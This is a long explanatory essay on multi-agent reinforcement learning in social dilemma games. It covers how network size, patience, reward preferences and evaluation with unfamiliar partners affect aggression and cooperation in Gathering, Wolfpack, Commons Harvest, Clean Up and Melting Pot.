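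A second prediction is that network size should affect an agent's choice between peace and aggression only when it improves one policy more than the other. Suppose perfect peaceful play would earn 6 points and perfect aggressive play 8, and the two are equally difficult, so an agent achieves the same fraction of each. An agent at 50% would earn 3 points from peaceful play or 4 from aggressive play, and one at 90% would earn 5.4 or 7.2. Aggression earns more in both cases, so a larger network would score higher but make the same choice.

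Researchers could test this by changing the difficulty and leaving the rewards alone. If the beam in Gathering aimed itself, small networks should become nearly as aggressive as large ones. If each wolf received a signal when its partner was in range, small networks should cooperate as much as large ones. The three experiments in the 2017 paper instead change the environment's rewards and rules, or the agents, so the evidence for the role of difficulty remains indirect.

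### "It all depends on the game"

REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, treats the finding as too obvious to need explaining. It says of the DeepMind team, "I am surprised that they are surprised." The post argues that some games reward cooperation and others don't, and that more sophisticated strategies simply bring out the difference. However, it reverses the results, reporting more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. That may be only a slip, but it counts against the claim that anyone could see the answer by looking at the games.

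Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, went further and argued that the Gathering experiment reveals "nothing at all", because an agent that can shoot will shoot when shooting helps it win. This is a fair answer to anyone shocked that the agents fired, but it doesn't explain the effect of network size, since agents with small networks had the same beam and used it less.

The REINS objection is correct if "the game" means everything about Gathering and Wolfpack, including how the beam works and how the prey moves. Leibo and colleagues agree with it in that sense, but their claim is about the payoff matrix alone. Both games can produce Prisoner's Dilemma matrices, so a model that contains only the matrix cannot distinguish them and would give no reason for capacity to have opposite effects. If anything, better learners should discover sooner that defecting earns a higher payoff whatever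 the other player does, and so should defect more in both games.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Wolfpack has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs only at some settings. If the larger networks cooperated more mainly at its Stag Hunt settings, the payoffs would explain much of the result, and the REINS post would be largely right. A clean test would compare the effect of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack at one setting each, both with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and preferably with similar amounts of greed and fear. Leibo and colleagues report the types of matrix and the effect of network size separately, so their text doesn't provide this comparison.

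Even at a true Prisoner's Dilemma setting, difficulty would explain why small networks fail to hunt together in Wolfpack, but not why large ones cooperate. An agent that has mastered both policies should still defect, because defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. This problem doesn't arise in Gathering, where the payoffs favour the harder policy.

The wolves may have learned to wait when their partner was close and to capture the prey alone when their partner was far away, rather than following either of the two policies in the matrix. This mixed policy might earn more than consistent cooperation or consistent defection, and it would raise the number of team captures. It is also harder to learn than hunting alone, so larger networks would be more likely to find it. This fits the explanation in terms of difficulty, but it would mean that the two-by-two matrix omits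 the most important policy.

A defender of matrix games could also reply that each network size should have its own matrix. Empirical payoffs include the effects of the agents' mistakes, as the Stag Hunt measurements by Yasir and colleagues showed. In the worked example, attacking a peaceful rival lowers an agent's score by 2 with the small network and raises it by 3 with the large one. Greed would therefore be negative in the small network's matrix and positive in the large one's, and the two matrices would correctly predict different behaviour.

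But a researcher could fill in these matrices only after training both networks and measuring how well they attack. The matrices would then record some of the effect of difficulty, but the payoffs alone couldn't explain or predict it. The matrices would also miss cases where agents never learn a policy that would have earned more reward. In the study by Yasir and colleagues, for example, agents kept foraging although hunting with a willing partner earned far more.

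### How the press reported it

Much of the news coverage in February 2017 turned the result into a story about intelligent machines becoming violent. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* said that more sophisticated networks were more aggressive. ScienceAlert wrote that "sabotage, greed, and aggression set in" only with more complex agents, and that the AI turned aggressive when it felt it was about to lose. Its article describes the rules of Wolfpack at some length but leaves out that larger networks cooperated more in that game. That omission matters most because the two results together rule out the simple claim that intelligence causes aggression, as well as the simple claim that it causes kindness.

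The agents had no concept of losing, because each learned to collect apples for itself, got no reward for finishing ahead, and could not see the score. Tagging earned no points either, as ScienceAlert itself mentions. HuffPost UK concluded that "the aggression was rewarded", but the reward was only indirect, and the pair as a whole gained nothing from it.

Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* gave a better account. It covered both games and explained that aiming is complicated, so agents with less capacity tend to fall back on collecting. But it described the players as peaceful at first and hostile once the fruit ran low, as if they changed during a single game. The difference was between agents trained at different levels of scarcity. A Bloomberg report, reprinted by TechCentral, introduced the Gathering result with the words "rather chillingly" but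 also gave the Wolfpack result and the explanation based on difficulty. IFLScience later said the study was really about cooperation, but wrote that the more complex agents learned to cooperate "faster". The paper compared how often they cooperated, not how quickly they learned to.

Morris (2017), in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, reported both results but drew the alarming conclusion from the first that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another". This is true in the sense that the agents' rewards gave no weight to a rival's welfare. But it was equally true of the small networks, which were more peaceful, and of the wolves that hunted together. The REINS post similarly argues that an agent that learns to cooperate has not acquired compassion, because it is still only optimising a function.

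Morris also questioned the DeepMind team's comparison of their agents to "homo economicus", the perfectly rational individual of economic theory, because real people aren't consistently rational. The network-size result is another reason to doubt the comparison, since the agents weren't perfectly rational either. A perfectly rational agent would find the best policy however hard it was to carry out, so adding hidden units wouldn't change its behavior. In the paper, Leibo and colleagues describe their model more modestly, as covering only the part of cooperation that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

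Aggression can count as cooperation in other settings. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) studied groups of five agents, each of which cared about particular neighbours in a social network. Some of the best-connected agents were among the most aggressive, and the study classes their behaviour as cooperative because they used aggression to stop others from depleting their group's resources. Aggression by agents at the edge of the network was selfish, and the study counts it as defection. Aggression to protect resources would have had no purpose in the 2017 Gathering game, because apples returned after a fixed time however many the players took.

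## How well does network size measure capability?

Leibo and colleagues suggest treating the number of hidden units in an agent's network as its cognitive capacity. Business Standard's *Google just found the question it can't answer* went further and called the agents with larger networks "more intelligent". But an agent could also be more capable because it looks further ahead or has more experience to draw on. The 2017 study varied rough equivalents of both, and neither had the same effect as network size.

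### Patience and stored experience

Agents that discounted the future less defected more in both games, as described earlier. The invented numbers for Gathering show how much this could matter there. An attacker aims for five steps and then collects 0.2 apples per step for 25, while a player who shares collects 0.1 per step for all 30. Discounting changes which is worth more:

| Discount factor | Value of attacking a peaceful rival | Value of sharing |
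|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Leibo and colleagues don't explain the Wolfpack result. The delay that waiting for a partner adds to later hunts doesn't seem to explain it, because patient wolves should still cooperate more when that delay is counted. Suppose a wolf can catch a prey every 20 steps alone, and waiting adds ten steps to each hunt. Counting the later hunts, a wolf with a discount factor of 0.99 should wait if the team reward is at least 1.6 times the lone reward, while a wolf with a factor of 0.9 should wait only if it is at least 3.1 times.

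The cause may instead lie in learning, though this is a guess. A patient agent's estimates depend on more distant rewards, and therefore on a longer chain of other estimates. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that errors compound in this kind of learning, especially when rewards are rare or delayed. Patient wolves may therefore have had more trouble learning to hunt together. But patience should also have made attacking harder to learn in Gathering, so this explanation works only if the stronger incentive to attack there outweighed the extra difficulty.

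The discount factor is an odd measure of capability because it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Two agents with different discount factors could both play perfectly and still behave differently. Patience is more like a personality trait, and Leibo and colleagues introduce this experiment with psychological research on traits such as concern for future consequences. They add that their simple agents have no direct equivalent of these traits.

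The larger store of experience, which reduced defection in both games, holds about 1,000 episodes, compared with about 100 in the default store. A larger store gives an agent access to older games but no extra practice. Once both stores are full, the average training example is about 50 episodes old in the default store and 500 in the larger one.

Leibo and colleagues think the extra examples improve dodging and coordination. But a larger store also keeps older examples of how the other player used to behave, which could make an agent slower to adapt. Firing in Gathering mostly increased during training, so an agent that learned more slowly might fire less without being any better at dodging. There is no obvious equivalent explanation for Wolfpack. Researchers could test the slower-learning explanation in Gathering by having the same trained attacker play against agents with each store size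 and counting the hits.

Whether "more capable" agents cooperate more depends on which property "capable" refers to and, for network size, on the game. The paper plots each property separately, so it gives no prediction for an agent with all three advantages.

### What the 2017 comparison can support

With only two network sizes, we can't tell how aggression would change with even larger networks. It might keep rising, level off once agents aim well, or fall if agents become much better at dodging.

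All the agents also used the same learning algorithm, which explores by taking random actions. An algorithm that explores more systematically might train small networks to attack too, which would narrow the gap.

The effect of network size on aggression may also depend on the number of players. Suppose apples appear at a fixed rate and the players share them equally. Removing one of two players doubles the attacker's share, but removing one of ten raises each remaining player's share by only about 11%, and the eight bystanders gain as much as the attacker without spending any time aiming. Better aim would therefore help an attacker much less in a larger group, and network size might have little effect on aggression.

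Results in reinforcement learning can vary considerably when researchers repeat the same training with different random seeds. Leibo and colleagues don't say in their text how many training runs they did or how much the results varied between runs. In the companion article, they write that the agents played "many thousands of times", but this refers to games played during training.

The larger network was more aggressive at every level of scarcity in the paper's graph, which is somewhat reassuring. If size made no difference and the networks were trained separately for each level, the larger one would be more aggressive at all five levels only about 3% of the time. That calculation wouldn't hold if the levels shared some source of random variation.

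### What mixed matches would add

Leibo and colleagues appear to have changed both players' networks together, so that large networks played large ones and small networks played small ones. An agent with a large network may have fired more because its own network was larger or because its rival's was. Suppose two small-network agents each fire on 10% of steps and two large-network agents each fire on 20%. Both explanations fit those figures, but they differ in the mixed matches:

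| Agent's network | Rival's network | Firing rate if only the agent's own network matters | Firing rate if only the rival's network matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 10% | 10% |
| Small | Large | 10% | 20% |
| Large | Small | 20% | 10% |
| Large | Large | 20% | 20% |

If an agent's aggression depends only on the size of its own network, the cause is probably its skill at attacking. If it depends only on the size of the rival's network, agents may be firing mainly in response to attacks. Mixed matches would also show whether the agent with the larger network ends up with more apples, which matches between agents with same-sized networks can't.

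In Wolfpack, a pair with one small and one large network might cooperate as little as a pair with two small ones. In the earlier example, a small-network wolf does its part of a joint hunt correctly 30% of the time and a large-network wolf 80%. Together they would succeed 24% of the time, below the 50% needed to make a joint hunt worthwhile. The large-network wolf would do better hunting alone, and its lone-wolf capture rate would then make it look as uncooperative as its partner.

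The mixed pairs would need to train together from the start. If researchers paired agents only after training them separately, the agents could coordinate poorly just because they had not trained with each other.

### Replications and later tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the network-size result. The 2018 study that trained its own Gathering agents doesn't test the effect of capacity.

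Later work on social dilemmas usually treats network size as a fixed setting. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses two layers of 50 units in the game Gathering, but apples there grow back faster when more remain nearby, so overharvesting can destroy the supply. The study also changed a rule that let two agents remove each other simultaneously, because agents had learned to keep each other permanently out of play. Anyone replicating the 2017 result would have to match details like these. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), the default network for Harvest, another apple-gathering game, has one image-processing layer followed by layers of 32 and 16 units.

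Two studies varied network size. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 units. Where agents could punish each other, cooperation varied much more with the smaller network, so the researchers chose 128 units for consistency. This comparison concerns the reliability of the results rather than whether larger networks cooperate more. Repeated runs matter because, with only a few, a difference in reliability could look like a difference in average behaviour.

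*eQMARL* (2024), a study of quantum methods for training agents, also tested ordinary networks with 3, 6, 12 and 24 hidden units, with ten runs of each. It used the Coin Game, where agents can collect coins of their own colour or harm another agent by taking its coins. The study measured both score and the share of own-colour coins, so its design is close to what a test of capacity and cooperation needs. For one of the ordinary methods, the researchers selected 12 units rather than 24 as the best size. But the agents trained with a partly shared critic (a network that estimates future reward), so they weren't independent learners like the 2017 agents.

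Better evidence supports one assumption behind the 2017 explanation, that harder tasks make more use of a larger network. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of different sizes on recorded play from several team tasks. Performance improved with size and then levelled off, at much smaller sizes on the easier tasks. This fits the idea that a small network is enough for collecting apples but not for hitting a moving rival. However, these tasks don't pit individual interests against the group's, and recorded play doesn't change as the agents learn.

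Until recently, the available software made a replication awkward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SocialJax* that an open-source collection from 2019 contained only two social dilemmas, Clean Up and Harvest. Their own collection has nine games, but not Gathering or Wolfpack. One of the nine, Coop Mining, resembles Wolfpack in structure, since an agent can mine iron alone but needs partners to mine the more valuable gold. Guo and colleagues compare learning algorithms and ways of sharing rewards rather than network sizes.

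Their software makes a size comparison much faster. It can run a billion steps of a simple game in under three hours on one graphics processor. The same training in Melting Pot, an earlier collection of multi-agent games, takes about 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the training library. At three hours each, ten runs at each of five network sizes would take about 150 hours, as long as one Melting Pot run with the faster library, though the largest networks would need somewhat more time.

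### Why a larger network may learn less

Network size is a good measure of capability only if larger networks learn better, and in reinforcement learning they often don't. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with networks of 2.4 million to 80 million parameters. Performance fell as the networks grew, both for DQN and for several newer algorithms.

Part of the cause is that the training data keep changing. Creus Castanyer and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. Both shallow and deep networks learned the task when each image kept the same label. When the researchers periodically reshuffled the labels, the shallow networks partly recovered, but the deeper ones failed to adapt because the error signals that adjust their weights had become too small. In the Atari agents, deeper networks also had more units that had stopped responding to almost any input.

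Reinforcement learners face similar changes, and more of them when, as Willi (2026), in *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, explains, several agents learn at once.

These results are consistent with the 2017 finding. Even the smallest network in the Atari tests had about 70 times as many parameters as the default Gathering agent, and the 2017 networks, with two hidden layers by default, were probably too shallow for this problem to affect them much. But the results make it risky to extend the 2017 trend to much larger networks. An agent with a large enough network might aim worse than one with a medium-sized network and therefore attack less.

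Size can help again if the network's design or training method changes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added shortcut connections between layers and changed how the weights are updated, and larger networks then performed well. Across 57 Atari games, the median improvement over the standard agent was 83%. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that ordinary networks got worse beyond about 17 million parameters, while networks with many connections removed kept improving. Willi reports similar gains from dividing part of a network into specialised modules.

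Some kinds of training seem to benefit more readily from larger networks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), agents generated their own training signal, and deepening their networks from 4 to 64 layers let them benefit from larger batches of training examples. Network size can therefore change the effect of other settings. In the 2017 games, for example, a larger store of experience might help only agents whose networks are large enough to use it. Varying one property at a time wouldn't reveal this.

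It also matters where the extra parameters are. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) used one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Shrinking the first made little difference as long as the second kept its full size. A network also may not use all its parameters. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed up to 95% of a trained network's parameters with almost no loss of performance.

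Parameter count therefore describes what a network could represent, not what it has learned to do. A better measure of capability would be how often an agent hits a standard moving target in Gathering, or completes a joint hunt with a standard partner in Wolfpack. Researchers could then compare agents with the same network size but different levels of skill. If the more accurate Gathering agents also attacked more often, that would support the 2017 explanation more directly than another comparison of network sizes.

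## What happens when many agents become skilled at using a shared resource?

An agent can also become more capable without a larger network, by training for longer. In the two-player Gathering game, skilled collectors did no lasting harm because the apples always grew back. If regrowth depends on how many apples are left, agents that each get better at collecting can end up collecting fewer apples in total. This happened in a twelve-player game that DeepMind researchers built in the same year. The agents then learned to attack each other, and the apples recovered.

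### The rules of Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Players of Commons Harvest collect apples worth one point each. The chance that a collected apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares. In the original version, the chance is 10% per step with five or more apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch that players pick clean therefore stays bare until the episode ends.

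Suppose, as a simplification, that a patch has nine squares where apples can grow and that each square counts as near all the others. The number of apples left standing then determines how fast new ones appear:

| Apples left | Chance of regrowth per empty square | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

An agent alone in a patch does best if it leaves five apples unpicked. When rivals are present, an agent that leaves an apple gives up a guaranteed point, and another agent may take that apple a moment later.

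In Clean Up, agents must work to maintain the shared resource, rather than limit how much they take. Apples grow in an orchard, but waste builds up in a river some distance away and slows their growth. If nobody cleans the river, the waste eventually reaches a level at which no apples grow. Cleaning earns no points and takes an agent away from the orchard, while every agent can eat the apples that result.

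Some papers, including *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, call the commons game "Gathering". Others, such as Gallego's, use that name only for the game with timed regrowth. A claim about aggression in "Gathering" may therefore refer to either game.

### Better harvesting, fewer apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve agents in Commons Harvest. Each agent learned independently with its own DQN, which by default was the same size as in the two-player study. Agents could fire a beam, and a single hit removed the target for 25 steps. Neither player gained or lost points from the hit itself.

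An individual agent's score says little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that all the agents together collect per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if everyone collects the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples. Steady collection through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, while stripping the map in the first 200 steps gives about 100.
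- Peace is again the average number of agents in play, here at most 12.

The researchers first trained one agent alone on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The agent learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing. The learning algorithm could therefore find a sustainable way to harvest when no other agent was there to take the apples left behind.

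With twelve agents on a larger map, training went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across. This left plenty of apples to regrow, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents then learned to head for dense patches. They largely stopped tagging, which brought them no benefit, so peace rose while sustainability slowly fell.

After about 900 episodes, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they picked apples faster than the apples could grow back. In a typical episode, the last apple was gone about halfway through. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

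Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. The agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for them, and they gradually began tagging each other when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose and eventually slightly exceeded their starting levels.

### Did the fighting protect the apples?

Aggression and sustainability rose together in the last phase, but longer training could have caused both. Perolat and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment without the tagging action. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, which is good evidence that tagging helped.

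Aggression helped sustain the resource by reducing the number of harvesters. To keep four of the twelve agents out at all times, the other eight would each need to land one hit every 50 steps. They could then harvest freely with less risk of emptying a patch. *Gossip Agents* summarises this result by saying that sustainability came from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint.

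In the 2017 Gathering game, an agent in a larger group would gain less from removing a rival, because bystanders would share the benefit. This probably does not apply to Commons Harvest, because its apples grow in patches. Removing a rival from a patch mainly benefits whoever is harvesting there, often the attacker.

A further experiment supports this reading. When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it took over a small territory, kept the others out, and collected more apples than they did. It harvested its territory sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. An agent that can keep others out has the same reason to leave apples growing as an agent that is alone.

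The agents still fought more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues estimated the average return of taggers and non-taggers for every possible mix of the two. Late in training, an agent did better as a tagger whatever the others did, so self-interest led all twelve agents to become taggers. The group's average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Some aggression protected the apples, but more than that created another social dilemma, because each additional tagger gained by tagging while the group's average return fell.

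Returns were also less equal on maps divided by walls than on open maps, because one agent could exclude the others from a region by guarding its single entrance. The first agent to learn to do this could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map with an especially productive region, the others never caught up.

Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents that had a single layer of five hidden units with agents that had the default network. The two-player study had no mixed matches of this kind. Perolat and colleagues plotted the returns of both types of agent in an appendix, but they drew no conclusion about network size in the text.

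### Giving agents a dislike of inequality

The tragedy might come from what the agents are rewarded for. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested this with groups of five agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. The study replaced the time-out with a fine that took 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that imposed it. Fined agents stayed in the game, so fines could protect the apples only by changing how others behaved. Agents rewarded only for their own points failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

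The researchers then changed the rewards so that agents disliked inequality. In training, an agent received

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead).

The first term is what the agent earns at that step. Agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, so the two penalties compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first penalty envy and the second guilt. Suppose an agent eats an apple, which brings its recent total to 2, while two others have 3 and the remaining two have 1. Averaged over all four others, the agent's shortfall is 0.5 and its lead is also 0.5. At the values that gave the strongest results, α = 5 and β = 0.05, the agent receives 1 − 2.5 − 0.025 = −1.525 for that step. Less inequality would raise this reward even if the agent collected no more apples.

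Envy and guilt each worked in a different game:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Two of the five agents cleaned steadily, and returns were high | No improvement |
| Commons Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Clean Up, a guilty agent can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others. Fining a free-rider does not teach it to clean. In Commons Harvest, agents must hold back, and an envious agent can fine a rival at the moment the rival takes too much. Envious agents collected many more apples but lost a large part of the gain to fines. Guilt avoided those losses, but it worked only when most of the group felt guilt, since selfish agents could exploit the rest.

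The timing of the signal mattered as much as the preference itself. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up, its benefit disappeared, and envy in Commons Harvest worked only when it coincided with the overharvesting. Agents with delayed signals disliked inequality just as much, but they could no longer connect it with the actions that had caused it. Inequity aversion therefore gave agents both a reason to cooperate and early feedback about harm that would otherwise have shown up much later.

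The later paper *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports a consistent result in Harvest, where the baseline learners' collective reward rose to a peak and then fell to a much lower level. Agents with altruistic and fairness preferences improved more slowly but kept improving. They finished at about the baseline learners' peak, so the preferences prevented the collapse without raising the peak reward.

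### Selfish, prosocial and altruistic populations

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents played Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. Each agent earned its own points, minus a penalty that grew as the split between its reward and the others' average reward moved further from a target split. The target gave selfish agents everything, prosocial agents an even split, and altruistic agents nothing.

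| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Prosocial | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Altruistic | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mostly altruistic | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The selfish agents started with negative scores because they fined each other constantly. They soon learned to stop, which raised their returns, but they did not learn to cooperate. Training made them more peaceful, whereas it eventually made the agents of Perolat and colleagues more aggressive. This is probably because a time-out beam removes a competitor for 25 steps, while with a fining beam the attacker loses a point and the competitor stays where it was.

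The prosocial populations did little better than the selfish ones. Their preference concerns only how evenly the agents divide the reward, regardless of how large the total is. In HarvestPatch, the selfish agents' returns were already nearly equal, so a preference for equality gave agents little reason to change their behavior.

Altruists did much better in total, though a few agents received most of the reward. Altruists preferred that others get the apples, so a minority specialised in eating them. HarvestPatch may have lasted longer partly because few agents were harvesting, much as tagging had reduced the number of harvesters in the earlier experiment. Mixed populations shared the reward more evenly in both games and earned by far the highest return in Clean Up. McKee and colleagues had tuned the strength of the preferences on altruistic populations, so the comparison may somewhat favour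 altruists and near-altruists.

### Lack of skill or lack of motive?

Agents can fail in these games because they have no reason to cooperate or because they cannot learn how. To tell which, researchers can keep the game and learning algorithm the same and change only whose reward the agents learn from. Guo and colleagues did this in SocialJax with groups of seven agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps instead of learning Q values. Each agent passed part of every reward to the others, and the size of that part set how much it valued another agent's apple relative to its own. When this relative value was 0, each agent learned only from its own apples, and when it was 1, all agents learned from the same group reward, which is known as prosocial training (McKee and colleagues use "prosocial" differently).

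| Value of another agent's apple | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In Commons Harvest, the same algorithm scored about six times as much when agents shared all rewards as when they were self-interested. The self-interested agents left an average of less than one apple on the map, compared with about 24 under a shared reward. They could evidently have learned to harvest sustainably, so they failed mainly because of their incentives.

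Agents in Clean Up also scored zero because they lacked an incentive to cooperate, since a little reward sharing raised the score to 1,260. The score was highest at a sharing level of 0.5 and fell to 970 with full sharing. Agents that fully share rewards have no conflict of interest, so the remaining shortfall must come from difficulty in learning. Each agent in a group of seven then receives the same reward for an apple no matter who eats it, so it has trouble telling whether its own cleaning made a difference. At 0.5, an agent's own apples count twice as much as anyone else's, which makes it easier to detect the effects of its own behaviour. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

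The separation isn't perfect, because changing the rewards also changes how easily agents learn, as Hughes and colleagues showed with delayed signals. Still, it suggests that further training or a better algorithm would help most where agents already share an interest in the outcome, and that greater skill may otherwise only deplete the resource sooner.

SocialJax also tested agents that prefer an even split. On the open harvest map, they scored 68, compared with 80 for selfish agents and 255 for altruists. This agrees with McKee and colleagues' result and supports the idea that a preference for equality does little when everyone is equally poor.

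The self-interested agents in SocialJax did not show the recovery that Perolat and colleagues found. They scored only 71 on a map with two rooms, each with one entrance that an agent could guard with its beam. The learning algorithm may partly explain the difference, since Perolat and colleagues used DQN and SocialJax used PPO. Slower regrowth may also contribute, since a square in SocialJax has at most a 2.5% chance of regrowing an apple per step, compared with 10% in the original game.

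The two games also differ in why agents defect. Guo and colleagues pitted agents trained on a shared reward against self-interested ones and found that the motive in Commons Harvest is fear. An agent does better by holding back if everyone else does, but a single defector on the open map can ruin the harvest for everyone by taking the last apple in each patch. In Clean Up the motive is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough are cleaning, any other agent does better by staying in the orchard.

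In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) added hidden rules to both games and had teams of five language-model agents play them. In the harvest game, the agents had to find out which apples were worth most and which grew back fastest. In Clean Up, they had to find out which combinations of tools removed each kind of waste. Each team played five trials under the same rules and kept notes between trials.

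Learning the rules often raised the agents' scores but did not reliably sustain cooperation. Fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river, and every team in the harvest game eventually ran out of apples, including teams of Claude Opus 5.5, which was the strongest of the eight models in both games and discussed the dilemma explicitly in its notes. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each was tested on only three sets of hidden rules per game. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, though this lowered its own score, but no agent could save the apples alone because the others could always eat what it left.

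## Do stronger learning algorithms cooperate better with unfamiliar partners?

Most of the agents described so far played only with partners they had trained with. They had many episodes to adjust to each other's habits, so a good score could reflect a general ability to cooperate or just familiarity with those partners. When Lanctot and colleagues paired laser-tag players from separate training runs, scores fell sharply.

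Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, tests how well trained agents perform with agents they didn't train with. In its first results, the strongest algorithm's lead came mainly from competitive games. In social dilemmas, the reward that agents learned to maximise usually affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did, and rewarding agents for the group's success often made them perform worse with unfamiliar agents.

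### How the test works

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They illustrate the problem with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

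Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is a game's physical world and rules, such as the map and how objects move. The background population is a set of pre-trained co-players. Researchers can train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. But the focal agents meet the background players only in the test, and they can't learn during it.

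Focal players outnumber background players in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode. In one resident scenario of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, four focal players join three free-riders that eat apples and never clean. In a visitor scenario, three focal players join four background players that clean almost constantly and rarely eat, so the visitors do best by eating. In two other visitor scenarios, the background players switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and the visitors do best by cleaning while the others eat and eating while they clean, so no fixed habit suits all four scenarios.

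The designers train background players with special rewards, such as points for picking up one kind of item, and sometimes link the learned behaviours with a short script. One scripted player in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

This method can produce partners with a skill that ordinary agents lack. In one version of Commons Harvest, each room of apples has two entrances, so two players must guard it together and trust each other not to overharvest. Existing agents had great difficulty learning to do this. Leibo and colleagues trained the background players with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each then guarded one entrance and harvested one half, as a trustworthy partner would.

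### Whose points count

The main score is the focal per-capita return. If a scenario has m focal players with expected total rewards R₁ to Rₘ, it is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m.

The background players' rewards don't count. Suppose three visitors join four background players in Clean Up, with these invented results:

| Visitors' behaviour | Each visitor's reward | Each background player's reward | Focal per-capita return | Average over all seven |
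|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only eat | 300 | 10 | 300 | 134 |
| Help to clean | 150 | 200 | 150 | 179 |

Visitors who only eat score twice as high, although the seven players together would do better if the visitors helped. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate cooperation. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, the designers describe exploiting the background players as the rational choice, because those players always cooperate.

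Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) don't use the total reward across all players in *Melting Pot 2.0*, their report on the suite's second version, because that total is always zero in the suite's purely competitive games.

The test also draws each focal player at random from the trained population, so a team can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose two of seven trained Clean Up agents clean and the other five only eat. Four random draws would include no cleaner 26% of the time and two or more cleaners only 32% of the time.

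A third kind of test, universalization, fills every place in the game with copies of a single agent, leaving no background players, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. Seven copies of an agent that cleans would leave the apples uneaten, while seven copies of one that eats would soon run out of apples.

### The first experiment

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players in each game. Leibo and colleagues trained a group of agents on every substrate with each of three algorithms:

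- A3C, an established general-purpose method, adjusts the policy directly with the help of a second estimate of future reward.
- V-MPO, also general-purpose, was newer and held the best results on many single-agent benchmarks.
- OPRE, which its designers made specifically for games with several learners, chooses among 16 simpler policies.

Every agent trained for a billion steps, 25 times as long as the agents in the original Gathering experiments. The researchers also trained prosocial versions of all three, which learned from the group's average reward instead of their own.

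Leibo and colleagues estimated rough limits on the possible scores using an agent that acted at random and "exploiters", A3C agents that each trained directly on a single test scenario. To average across games, they rescaled the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1.

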